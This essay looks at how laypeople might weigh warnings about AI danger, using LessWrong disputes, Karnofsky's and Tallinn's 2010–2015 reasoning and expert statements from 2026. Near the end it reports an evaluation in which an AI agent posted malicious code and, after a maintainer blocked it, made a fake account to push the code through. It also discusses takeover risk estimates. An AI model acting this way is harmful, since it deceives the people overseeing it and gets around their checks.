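In July 2010 a LessWrong user named Roko argued that a future AI built to carry out humanity's wishes might punish people who had known about the danger from AI and had not given all their spare income to reduce it. The threat would push people to donate now, and it would work best on those who had thought about it. Roko concluded that nobody should build such an AI. According to the Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, other users generally rejected the argument. They pointed out that once the AI existed, it would gain nothing by torturing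 people for past decisions.

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, partly in capital letters. He deleted the post and the discussion under it, and banned the subject for several years. Roko left the site. Yudkowsky wrote that the post might give people nightmares and give distant superintelligences a motive for blackmail, though he doubted anyone knew enough to be at risk.

The ban made the idea famous. An editor of RationalWiki, a site critical of pseudoscience, inferred that LessWrong's users believed the argument, and RationalWiki became the main source on the affair for years. An outsider who checked what other sources said about LessWrong, as good fact-checkers do, would have been misinformed. *Roko's basilisk* notes that the outlets repeating the claim had cited no evidence for it apart from the moderation.

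It also attracted some odd protests. In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, a user called waitingforgodel announced that he had kept a promise, made seven weeks earlier, to raise the risk of human extinction by 0.0001 per cent if Yudkowsky censored another post. He said his method was to send emails, and perhaps make phone calls, promoting a law that he thought would make a dangerous AI more likely.

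Yudkowsky later wrote that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. He said he had thought the original argument was obviously wrong but feared that some variant might work. Even if that is true, the affair is evidence of a bad temper, a poor sense of how outsiders would react, and a willingness to act on very speculative reasoning. It is hardly evidence about whether AI is dangerous. One long-time reader seems to have drawn the right kind of conclusion when he wrote that the affair had significantly lowered his estimate of the Institute's chances of success and made him seriously consider that Yudkowsky had gone crazy.

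### Scoring him on the Crackpot Index

John Baez wrote his crackpot index for physics, but most of it would apply to anyone with a revolutionary theory. In February 1998 a member of the Extropians mailing list, which discussed radical future technology, reposted it in *Crackpot Index* (1998) and suggested that people there could take several of its provisions seriously. Yudkowsky was posting to the list by that December.

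The table applies the relevant items from Baez's index to what was visible by the end of 2010. It shows one score from a lenient reader and one from a harsh reader.

| Item | Points | Lenient | Harsh | What the difference depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting credit | −5 | −5 | −5 | Nothing |
| Each statement widely agreed to be false | 1 | 1 | 3 | Both count the nanotechnology forecast; the harsh reader adds the likeliest dates for the Institute's AI and the promises about Flare |
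| Each word in capital letters | 5 | 0 | 275 | The reply to Roko has 55, not counting abbreviations, but it is a forum comment and not a theory |
| Each coined term without a proper definition | 10 | 0 | 10 | Whether "extrapolated volition" has a proper definition, since Yudkowsky described the result and not the method |
| Claiming to be at the cutting edge of a "paradigm shift" | 10 | 0 | 10 | Flare's documentation made a similar claim in other words |
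| Bringing up ridicule of one's past theories | 20 | 0 | 20 | Whether this covers Yudkowsky's writing about people who dismissed him |
| Praising a theory without explaining it | 20 | 0 | 20 | The page for applicants praised a theory "considerably deeper" than the one online |
| A revolutionary theory with no concrete testable predictions | 50 | 0 | 50 | The early forecasts were testable, but the later warning had no date |
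| **Total** | | **−4** | **383** | |

The two readers agree about the facts, but their totals differ by 387 points. Most of the harsher total comes from one angry comment. Without it, the total is 108, and nearly half of that is a penalty for making no testable predictions. That penalty is strange, because Yudkowsky was also penalized for testable predictions he had made. Most of the index's heavily weighted items don't apply to him. He didn't blame a conspiracy for his obscurity or compare his critics to Nazis.

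*The PrimePages' Crackpot index*, Chris Caldwell's adaptation of the list for a forum on prime numbers, subtracts 5 points for each refereed publication in a closely related area. This addition seems sensible, but it would have made little difference to Yudkowsky's score.

LessWrong's users had the same trouble that August with checklists for recognising cults. One commenter thought that belief in the Singularity did not come close to fitting any of the seven lists on Wikipedia. Another applied two of the lists and concluded that LessWrong was probably a cult by both, partly because people told anyone who disagreed to go and read the Sequences. A third applied the same two lists, objected that nobody treated the Sequences as infallible, and classed the site as "probably not a cult".

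### Evidence in the Institute's favour

Nick Bostrom, who directed Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, co-edited the 2008 book that contained Yudkowsky's chapter on AI. He invited Yudkowsky to write a second chapter, on biases in judging global risks. Yudkowsky has no degree, and academic editors rarely ask that of someone without one. In August 2010 a LessWrong commenter argued that anybody who thought well of Bostrom should think Yudkowsky less likely to be a crackpot.

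By Goldman's test, Bostrom's support counts only if he could have noticed Yudkowsky's mistakes, and he evidently could. On the Extropians list in December 1998, Yudkowsky argued for letting a superintelligent AI choose its own morality. Bostrom, who was plainly not a disciple, answered that an AI could be highly intelligent without having any motive to act morally. That point later became one of the best-supported steps in Yudkowsky's own case. But the two had belonged to the same small community for a decade, and inviting someone to write a chapter is much weaker support than endorsing everything in it.

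LessWrong's "about" page also named the Future of Humanity Institute as one of the site's backers. This adds less than it seems to, because the institute's reputation rests mostly on Bostrom's, which has already been counted. The Singularity Summit listed Google and *Scientific American* among its partners, which shows that the conference was respectable but not that its organisers were right.

Yudkowsky had publicly retracted his early views. His website told readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Gardner's cranks persist whatever the evidence, so this counts for something. It doesn't erase the failed forecasts, though, and Garfinkel found that when Yudkowsky wrote about his early mistakes he mainly explained why he had been slow to see AI as a threat. He said little about why his dates had been wrong. (He has since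 made fun of them, including a 1999 estimate that put superhuman AI in 2020 and a nanotechnology war before 2015.)

The best evidence in the Institute's favour may be the criticism on its own forum. Kruel's post drew more than 500 comments, including a detailed reply from Yudkowsky. Someone also shared Goertzel's attack, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, there. "Once one person starts being critical, critics start coming out of the woodwork," one user observed in August 2010. Yudkowsky had banned discussion of one subject, but the ban did not cover criticism of his own competence.

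Money doesn't look like much of a motive either. A commenter who downloaded the Institute's tax return found that it had paid Yudkowsky $88,610 in 2008, in a town where the median income was about $69,000.

### What AI experts thought

By 2010, leading AI researchers had considered some of the Institute's claims and were mostly unconvinced. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on the long-term future of the field. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. They talked by email and phone for several months and met in California in February 2009.

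The chairs summarised the results that August in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). They reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The interim report doesn't include that explanation, as a LessWrong user complained at the time.

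For an outsider, rejection by experts should count heavily against a claim if they have examined the argument for it, and hardly at all if they haven't. The AAAI panel falls somewhere in between. The participants reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but only one of three subgroups dealt with such long-term worries. The chairs mention the futurist Ray Kurzweil, novels and films as examples of radical views, but they never mention the Institute.

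The panel members still agreed that more research into understanding and verifying how complex systems behave would be valuable, "to minimize unexpected outcomes". Some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that people could study how likely the different kinds were. So the panel doubted the Institute's third and fourth claims but supported something close to the fifth.

Their comfort also seems to have depended on the field's slow pace, since Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI scientists openly called its progress somewhat disappointing. Selman later recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that the panel had found warnings from outside the field "too alarmist". He said that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds within five years, mainly because computer vision was finally starting to work.

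Kruel similarly asked why, if the danger was so great, better-known thinkers weren't using all their influence to warn people, or at least giving everything they had to the Institute. He named Kurzweil, Drexler, Robin Hanson, the novelist Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist Gary Drescher and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

Suppose each of the six would have a 30 per cent chance of being publicly alarmed if the danger were real and a 5 per cent chance if it weren't. If they decided independently, their silence would cut the odds that the danger is real to about a sixth of what they were. If they were all silent for one shared reason, it would cut the odds by only about a quarter. Hanson wasn't exactly silent, since he had debated Yudkowsky at length and disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve. That disagreement is more useful to know about than the fact that he hadn't donated. Declining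 to give everything to the Institute is also evidence about the Institute as well as about AI.

### Asking for a PhD

In *Is That Your True Rejection?* (2008), Yudkowsky discussed people who dismissed his ideas about superintelligence by citing his lack of a PhD. He thought that most of them had rejected the ideas immediately for sounding like science fiction or a doomsday cult, and had settled on the missing PhD only when somebody asked for a reason.

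Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody objected to his lack of a PhD when he wrote about human rationality, although he had no PhD in that subject either. He predicted that if he got one, the same people would tell him to come back when he had tenure at a major university. He suspected that it would take something like a Nobel Prize for credentials alone to overcome an average listener's first impression. Drexler had spent six years working out the technical details of nanotechnology and had earned a PhD for it under Minsky. As far as Yudkowsky knew, the degree hadn't changed the mind of anyone who had told Drexler to get one.

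Hanson replied in the first comment that there need not be a single true objection. He said several facts can contribute to one estimate, and these could include whether Yudkowsky had a PhD and what people with PhDs said after reviewing his claims. He advised Yudkowsky to care less about average people and more about experts who could build on his work.

Hanson makes the stronger argument here, because the two men were answering different questions. Yudkowsky was explaining why people bring up the PhD. He may well be right that it is often an excuse, but it can still be a good reason. A commenter offered another explanation for his comparison with rationality. People can try out advice on clear thinking to see whether it works for them, which they can't do with a superintelligence.

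The same commenter said a science PhD is supposed to make students much less willing to extrapolate. They build a detailed model that fits all the data, design an experiment to test it, and watch it fail "nine times out of ten". A graduate student in computer vision found this hard to recognise, since he was spending his days writing software for sociologists. If the lesson is real, Yudkowsky had missed the usual way of learning it, though his failed forecasts could have taught him much the same thing.

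He said in the comments that he would submit a thesis if universities judged only whether it was an original and significant contribution. He added that without a PhD at stake, he might never write up the theory he had in mind. That can't have helped with Hanson's audience, because experts can't build on an unwritten theory.

### Self-doubt and forbidden conclusions

Jonah Sinick, a graduate student in pure mathematics, posted *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) on LessWrong under the name multifoliaterose. He wrote that most of the clever people he knew who had heard of Yudkowsky didn't find him credible, and that this had made them less willing to think about human extinction. Sinick concluded that remarks like the one about the meteorite had increased the risk of extinction, and would have done so even if they were true. He urged donors to withhold their money until the Institute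 made its staff more careful.

That is a charge about public relations. Sinick's evidence for it came from a small circle of acquaintances, and he acknowledged that Carl Shulman, who worked with the Institute, thought it had done the cause more good than harm.

 

The dispute became personal within a week. Sinick had begun posting during the Singularity Summit that August, and he published *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010) on the 19th. In it he wrote that in high school he had believed God had sent him to save the human race. He argued that nobody could have good reason to think himself the most important person in history without first doing something that visibly changed humanity's fate, and that anyone who did think so was suffering from "extreme delusions of grandeur". He suspected Yudkowsky of this, largely because Yudkowsky hadn't denied the belief when a commenter attributed it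 to him. In an edit, Sinick added that he had become much less sure because of an old post in which Yudkowsky doubted his own abilities.

The first commenter separated the accusation into four claims. Three are about the world (that it is in danger, that Friendly AI is possible and that Friendly AI would help), and only the fourth, that Yudkowsky's work contributes to Friendly AI, is about him. If the first three are true, even a small contribution would matter more than most people's work, so a high opinion of that work isn't in itself a delusion. The commenter did think Yudkowsky was overconfident about his technical ability.

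Yudkowsky asked whether Sinick's rule meant that no one was allowed to believe they were saving the world. He objected to "forbidden conclusions". He said his critics were ruling out a belief because of what it implied about the believer's psychology, then using that to reject factual premises they should judge on their own merits.

For anyone able to judge the premises, he is right. For someone who has to take his word for them, his word is weaker evidence because people are more likely to accept premises that make them important. Another commenter suggested a sensible middle course. It is probably sane to think that one's project may have a massive effect on the future and that one might turn out to be a key person on it, but believing that nobody else could possibly do the work needs far more evidence.

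Sinick then made the kind of mistake he was criticising. He put the chance that Yudkowsky would play a critical role in a successful Friendly AI project at less than one in a billion. Another commenter roughly calculated that the chance was at least one in 10,000, and pointed out that even someone who thinks this calculation has only a one-in-ten chance of being right should end up near one in 100,000.

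In October Sinick listed eight mistakes he had made in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, including the personal criticism and his failure to show drafts to a supporter of the Institute. He had learned from conversations with Shulman that he had misread some of the Institute's policies and hadn't known about some of its useful work. He also explained that his very low odds applied only to Yudkowsky building a Friendly AI with a dozen or fewer collaborators, not to Yudkowsky's advocacy.

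In February 2014 he added notes to both August posts, saying he had relied on a "somewhat unrepresentative picture" of the Institute. He thought his concerns had been legitimate but less important than he had believed, and he wrote that the criticisms no longer applied to MIRI. He never withdrew the observation that Yudkowsky's manner put people off.

### The danger and the Institute

People who judge a warning by its source also have to decide whose record counts. In 2015 the blogger Topher Hallquist accused the LessWrong community of "crackpot tendencies", mostly on the basis of Yudkowsky's beliefs. Scott Alexander replied in *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality* (2015) that this was fair in some respects, given Yudkowsky's influence. But he noted that Planned Parenthood's founder, Margaret Sanger, supported eugenics, and that this is a poor criticism of the organisation today. An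 idea is even less closely tied to its best-known advocate than an organisation is to its founder.

The table gives one possible set of likelihood ratios for the evidence available in 2010. The first column of figures is for the claim that AI poses a serious danger. The second is for the claim that the Institute was fit to reduce that danger, assuming it was real. Boasting, certainty about many-worlds and failed forecasts share a row because they may all come from the same overconfidence.

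| Evidence | AI is a serious danger | The Institute is fit to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| No degree and little outside review | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Overconfidence, including the failed forecasts and Flare | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| The deletion of Roko's post | 1 | 0.7 |
| Bostrom's support | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Retractions and open criticism | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| The AAAI panel's scepticism | 0.5 | 1 |
| **All together** | **0.52** | **0.28** |

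Someone who started at 20 per cent for both claims would end at about 11.5 per cent for the danger and 7 per cent for the Institute. Without the AAAI panel, the figure for the danger would have stayed close to 20 per cent, because the facts about Yudkowsky and his supporters roughly cancel out.

These ratios are guesses, and a harsher reader could lower most of them. But it would be hard to justify lowering the first column nearly as far as the second, because machines are no safer if a man misjudges his own abilities, loses his temper or abandons a programming language. One commenter on Sinick's second post concluded that people who thought badly of the Institute should still take the risk of extinction seriously, and could support Bostrom's institute in Oxford instead.

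## How GiveWell and Jaan Tallinn used both methods

Holden Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn each investigated the Institute in this period, and records of their thinking at the time survive. Karnofsky evaluated charities for a living, and Tallinn was a co-founder of Skype who had programmed computers for most of his life. They heard much the same case and discussed it with each other at length, but Tallinn became a donor and Karnofsky advised people not to give to the Institute.

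When Karnofsky wrote GiveWell's June 2010 post, which accepted the danger from AI but not the case for donating, he knew the subject only from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and talking to Michael Vassar, the Institute's president. In the comments that August, he explained that most arguments for charities that try to prevent human extinction bothered him because they sounded as though they would be equally good whatever the facts about the world, the proposals or the people involved. This is a serious complaint, because such an argument has a likelihood ratio of about one. But he also found most people who didn't support these charities "overly dismissive".

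In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed the Institute's staff. He told them that he agreed with many of their most controversial views, but his intuition was that their work wouldn't help. He gave that intuition little weight because he knew so little about AI research, and looked instead at the views of people who should know more. The famous ones mostly ignored the Institute's arguments, and the ones he knew personally tended to disagree with it for the same reasons he did. Many impressive people had spoken at the Singularity Summit, but few explicitly endorsed the Institute's mission or its ability to carry it out.

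He therefore asked for endorsements and for visible achievements, such as patents, publications or products that sold. He didn't think the mission required any of these, but he thought people with rare insight should be able to produce some, and suggested speech recognition or translation software. The staff answered that publishing work useful for building AGI could be dangerous, and that Flare might have been impressive if Yudkowsky had not decided it was the wrong problem. Both answers may be true, but a group with no ability could have given the same ones.

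Vassar had a more promising idea. He wanted to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of the research on confusing subjects such as diet, partly to show that making sense of the world is a skill. Outsiders could have checked the panel's results, which they couldn't do with a theory of Friendly AI.

### What expert silence means

Karnofsky told the staff that he had seen "few really knockdown answers" to their arguments, and that this could be because the people best placed to work on the problem were "more or less ignoring" the Institute. He had noticed that experts neither endorsed the arguments nor refuted them. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, written later for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell, he explained that he had assumed so important a topic must have experts, and that they had strong counterarguments but weren't bothering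 to engage.

That could have been true, since busy researchers seldom write refutations of fringe claims. But experts who had never looked at the arguments would be silent too. Suppose an observer starts with these probabilities:

| What the experts have done | Probability at first | Chance they would then be silent | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examined the arguments and found a strong objection | 60% | 40% | 41% |
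| Examined the arguments and accepted them | 5% | 20% | 2% |
| Never properly looked | 35% | 95% | 57% |

On these figures, experts' silence makes a hidden objection less likely. If experts with a strong objection would stay silent 80 per cent of the time instead of 40, the probability of a hidden objection is still about 58 per cent. Karnofsky's inference therefore depended on how often experts publish their objections, and he had little evidence about that.

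He could have asked them. Someone who rejected an argument after considering it should be able to state it fairly and say which step fails. If several experts have done this separately, they will probably name some of the same steps. People who have never examined the argument are more likely to find its main points new, or to object to something the Institute didn't claim. A layperson can notice these differences without being able to judge the objections. The AAAI panel came closest to a considered rejection, but its interim report left out the reasons.

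### Tallinn's search for a rebuttal

According to the staff Karnofsky interviewed, Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for anyone with a good rebuttal to the Institute's ideas. He concluded that he couldn't find one, and he became a donor and an open supporter.

Failing to find a strong rebuttal can be good evidence that none is in circulation. If Tallinn had an 80 per cent chance of hearing any strong rebuttal in circulation, his failure to hear one should cut the odds that one existed to a fifth of what they were. But a flawed argument that nobody has examined won't have a rebuttal in circulation either, as with Scott Alexander's underwater pyramids, which sceptics had no rebuttal for.

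Tallinn also had to judge whether each reply was any good, so his search was only as reliable as his judgment. Karnofsky heard the story from people who wanted his support, and they were unlikely to tell him about an entrepreneur who found a rebuttal and decided not to donate.

Karnofsky and Tallinn had noticed nearly the same thing, that good rebuttals were scarce. Karnofsky suspected that experts had rebuttals they hadn't shared, while Tallinn took the scarcity as a reason to support the Institute. Neither conclusion was reliable if the experts had never examined the arguments.

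Tallinn had some evidence that AI developers hadn't considered the problem. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published an edited transcript of a phone call that May and the emails that followed. On the call, Tallinn said that the AI developers he had talked to weren't necessarily aware of the problem. In June he wrote that developers of specialised AI usually weren't, and that those who were had often learned of it through the Institute's work. Such evidence could help distinguish developers who didn't know about the problem from those who had considered and dismissed it, though Tallinn was a donor and didn't say how many developers he had asked. Karnofsky replied to other points in the email but not to this one.

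### Where the two men disagreed

Tallinn put the chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster in double digits. On the call, he compared himself to someone with a terminal disease looking for a cure, and said that asking the Institute for commercial products was like requiring the cure to have some other use. He also compared the work to defusing a bomb. Dario Amodei, also on the call, replied that there might be no bomb, or that it might look so different from what they imagined that trying to defuse it would set it off. Karnofsky thought it was as if there was a bomb but none of them knew anything about bombs, so their ideas might not help a bomb squad that arrived later.

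Tallinn and Karnofsky didn't disagree much about when AGI might arrive. Tallinn gave it at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving within two decades, and Karnofsky said this didn't sound unreasonable. Most of their emails were about whether a powerful AI could work like Google Maps, as a tool that only reports its predictions. Tallinn accepted that somebody might build one, but he thought it would then be easy to attach a simple program that acted on the predictions. He also thought competing groups would feel pressure to cut the time their systems spent waiting for people. Karnofsky thought people would avoid this if it was unsafe. Now that AI agents are common, Tallinn's guess looks better.

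Near the end, Tallinn restated Karnofsky's position as a list of conditions. The first AGI would have to be a tool and have no side effects, and nobody could use it to build another kind of AGI. He gave the combination less than a 10 per cent chance because it contained "too many ANDs". Karnofsky replied that any prediction can be rephrased as a long list of conditions, and that the Institute's scenario seemed to him to be the one with too many. Both were right that each added condition makes a claim less likely, but each applied this to the other's view and treated his own as the default.

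Karnofsky also suggested that their disagreements were more about philosophy and intuitions about how people behave than about computer science. If so, he had been waiting for endorsements from people whose training covered only part of the question. Tallinn thought it was enough that they had found a concrete disagreement about how likely the tool scenario was.

Karnofsky wrote in one of the emails that he would change his mind if someone persuaded him "at the object level", meaning on the arguments themselves, or if he saw a broad enough consensus among people who ought to know better than he did.

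### Trusting his own objections

By May 2012, Karnofsky was giving his own judgment more weight. In the post that set out his three objections to the Institute's case, he wrote that he had long attributed his doubts to his inferior understanding. Since then he had talked at length with the Institute's supporters and with non-supporters who he believed understood the issues, and had read everything people had recommended to him as relevant. He now thought that nobody could dismiss his objections as "layman's misunderstandings".

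Karnofsky had good reason to trust his own judgment more, because he had taken his objections to the people most likely to refute them and they had not given a clear answer. But vague answers are only weak evidence that an objection is right. He allowed for this by writing that his points did not make a tight case and that many replies were possible.

He was less careful about establishing what the experts thought. He recalls in Open Philanthropy's account that friends in technical fields often found the idea of a tool intuitive. He came to see it as a strong candidate for the good argument behind experts' lack of support for the Institute. He had been looking for the experts' unstated objection, but he settled on his own without establishing that they shared it.

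His earlier modesty also had a drawback. Long before 2012, he doubted that AI would have to be an agent, but he didn't press the point until about mid-2011 because he assumed that experts had better arguments. Once he published his objection, the Institute had to answer it publicly. A layperson who defers to experts can still state an objection, and the reply may be useful to others.

### The Institute as an organisation

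In the same post, Karnofsky assessed the Institute as a place to donate. He looked closely at its best-known supporters and doubted that they agreed with it. The investor Peter Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which is an odd view for someone who expects AGI to be catastrophic by default. The futurist Ray Kurzweil seemed to expect safety to come from transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky had found no statement from either man endorsing the Institute's specific views. But he didn't discuss Moshe Looks, a more relevant example that Tallinn had given him. Looks, whom Tallinn described as Google's lead AGI developer, had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky.

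Karnofsky also thought the Institute had passed up chances to test itself. Its staff and supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational, and people had pointed him to the Sequences as proof. He had read most of them and enjoyed them, but he didn't think they showed that their author was unusually rational, just as good essays about basketball wouldn't show that their author played it well. He wanted to see evidence in the form of successful businesses, prestigious awards or clear innovations.

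He listed weak arguments and weak endorsements as separate faults, but they overlap, because experts who found the arguments vague would be less likely to endorse them.

Somebody had also stolen $118,803 from the Institute in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's $541,080 budget. (Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, dated the theft to 2010.) Karnofsky blamed a major failure of hiring or financial controls and complained that he could find no satisfactory public explanation.

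Muehlhauser had joined the staff in 2011 and agreed with much of this. In a comment on the post, he listed what the Institute had lacked before that September, including a strategic plan and a working donor database. He had found the remedies in a beginner's guide to running a charity. When he became director and phoned the Institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He attributed many of these failures to "a gap in general rationality" rather than a shortage of money, which was a damaging admission because the Institute's founder taught rationality. Yudkowsky replied that he had known he couldn't run the organisation and had hoped that others would.

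Muehlhauser's list of reforms included monthly progress reports and having three or four people regularly check the bank accounts. Karnofsky had promised to read up to 50,000 words of authorised replies, and the Institute sent him 13,940. The replies did not persuade him to recommend the Institute, but he had already counted Muehlhauser's frankness about the problems as a significant point in its favour.

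In the comments under Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), someone who knew about the board's discussions said the board had expected donors to punish the Institute for reporting the theft. It reported the theft anyway, partly out of honesty and partly to stop the thief from moving on to another charity. Another commenter knew of a charity that had suffered a larger theft and told nobody. If that is common, a reported theft is weaker evidence of unusually bad management than it appears, because some charities with clean records have hidden their thefts.

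### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began meeting more people who worked on AI. According to Open Philanthropy's account, he got the sense that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the Institute's concerns, or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing those concerns. In 2014 Open Philanthropy began a brief investigation and spoke to a few AI researchers about their views.

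Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published that year, gave Karnofsky a better test. He had skimmed it before it came out and thought its arguments were much the same as the Institute's, but clearer and more careful. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Instead it drew a great deal of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a problem. Karnofsky's friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. He didn't find the published criticisms compelling, and he saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools.

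After a conference on AI safety in early 2015, Karnofsky concluded that his "earlier guesses about strong latent counterarguments had been falsified". In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that no academic or other field could count as "the locus of relevant expertise" on the dangers of advanced AI. He had gone from sceptic to advocate of funding AI safety work.

The book's reception was good evidence against a hidden rebuttal, because the book's prominence gave experts a reason to present one. It was weaker evidence that the argument was right, because Bostrom was an Oxford professor and the peer-review experiment with a Nobel laureate's name suggests that readers are kinder to authors with a reputation. Karnofsky's change of view also had several causes. He had grown closer to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and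 many of whose members already worried about AI. He had also learned more about machine learning and now thought that agents might be easier to build than tools.

He didn't think he had been unreasonable before. He wrote that it took "the weight of new evidence" to change his mind, and that he still had much sympathy for people who held his old view. That seems fair for the book and the conference, which he couldn't have foreseen. But Tallinn had told him in 2011 that many developers didn't know about the problem, and he could have checked that within weeks. He resolved to be quicker next time by spending more time on strange but important arguments and needing less proof that experts had simply failed to engage with them. He also kept his rule against acting on an idea merely because it seems logical and has no obvious flaws.

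### Endorsements in 2026

An observer who followed expert opinion would have dismissed the warning after the AAAI panel and begun to reconsider around 2015. The warning would have been hard to ignore by 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his foundational work on AI, left industry and began to warn the public in earnest. But Tallinn had given AGI at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving within two decades, and by 2023 more than half of that time had passed. Someone who had to defer to experts would have done better to notice in 2011 that no field had examined the question, keep a middling probability, and support a modest effort to find out what the relevant researchers thought.

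Recent endorsements came from public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Hinton told the audience he and his peers had assumed throughout their careers that it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. He now thought that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed, and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

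The lecturer was Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge and anyone who tries to stop them is as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought the odds were "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. On a podcast published on 16 November, he put the risk over the next year nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

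An observer who defers to experts should give these statements more weight if they are independent. Suppose the observer gives the danger a 20 per cent chance, and an expert of this standing is three times as likely to raise the alarm if the danger is real as if it is not. One warning raises the probability to 43 per cent, and a second, fully independent warning would raise it to 69 per cent. By Goldman's test, the second warning would add nothing if the second expert had no chance of noticing the first one's mistakes.

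Hinton and Christiano are not fully independent sources. Hinton described the central difficulty as the difference between being intelligent and wanting what we want, a point Yudkowsky had been arguing for two decades. Christiano had worked with the Institute: in 2012 he helped its director and two others outline a paper on the case for AI risk, and he is almost certainly the "Paul" in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) who was developing mathematics from one of the Institute's workshops. Hinton also hosted the lectures at which Christiano spoke, so the fact that both gave warnings there is partly the result of an invitation.

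In January 2026 Good Ventures, the foundation that has supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, gave US$700,000 to support Hinton's work on AI safety, according to the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026). The gift can't explain why he started giving warnings, because he had been giving them since 2023.

But both men could have noticed if the argument was wrong. Hinton helped create the technology and had spent decades assuming the opposite, so his change of mind is better evidence than another statement from a lifelong believer. Christiano also relied on evidence that nobody had in 2010. He pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. He also described a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers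 share software. When a human maintainer blocked it, the agent created a fake user to argue that the code was acceptable.

A reader who studies that evaluation doesn't need Christiano's word for what happened, but his experience still helps in judging how much such behaviour matters. His interests don't obviously explain his warning. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, yet in the podcast he called on AI developers, including OpenAI, to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft. He also admitted that few people shared this view. Someone who defers to experts therefore needs to know what the rest of the field thinks, and why, since the most alarmed experts are the most likely to make the news.
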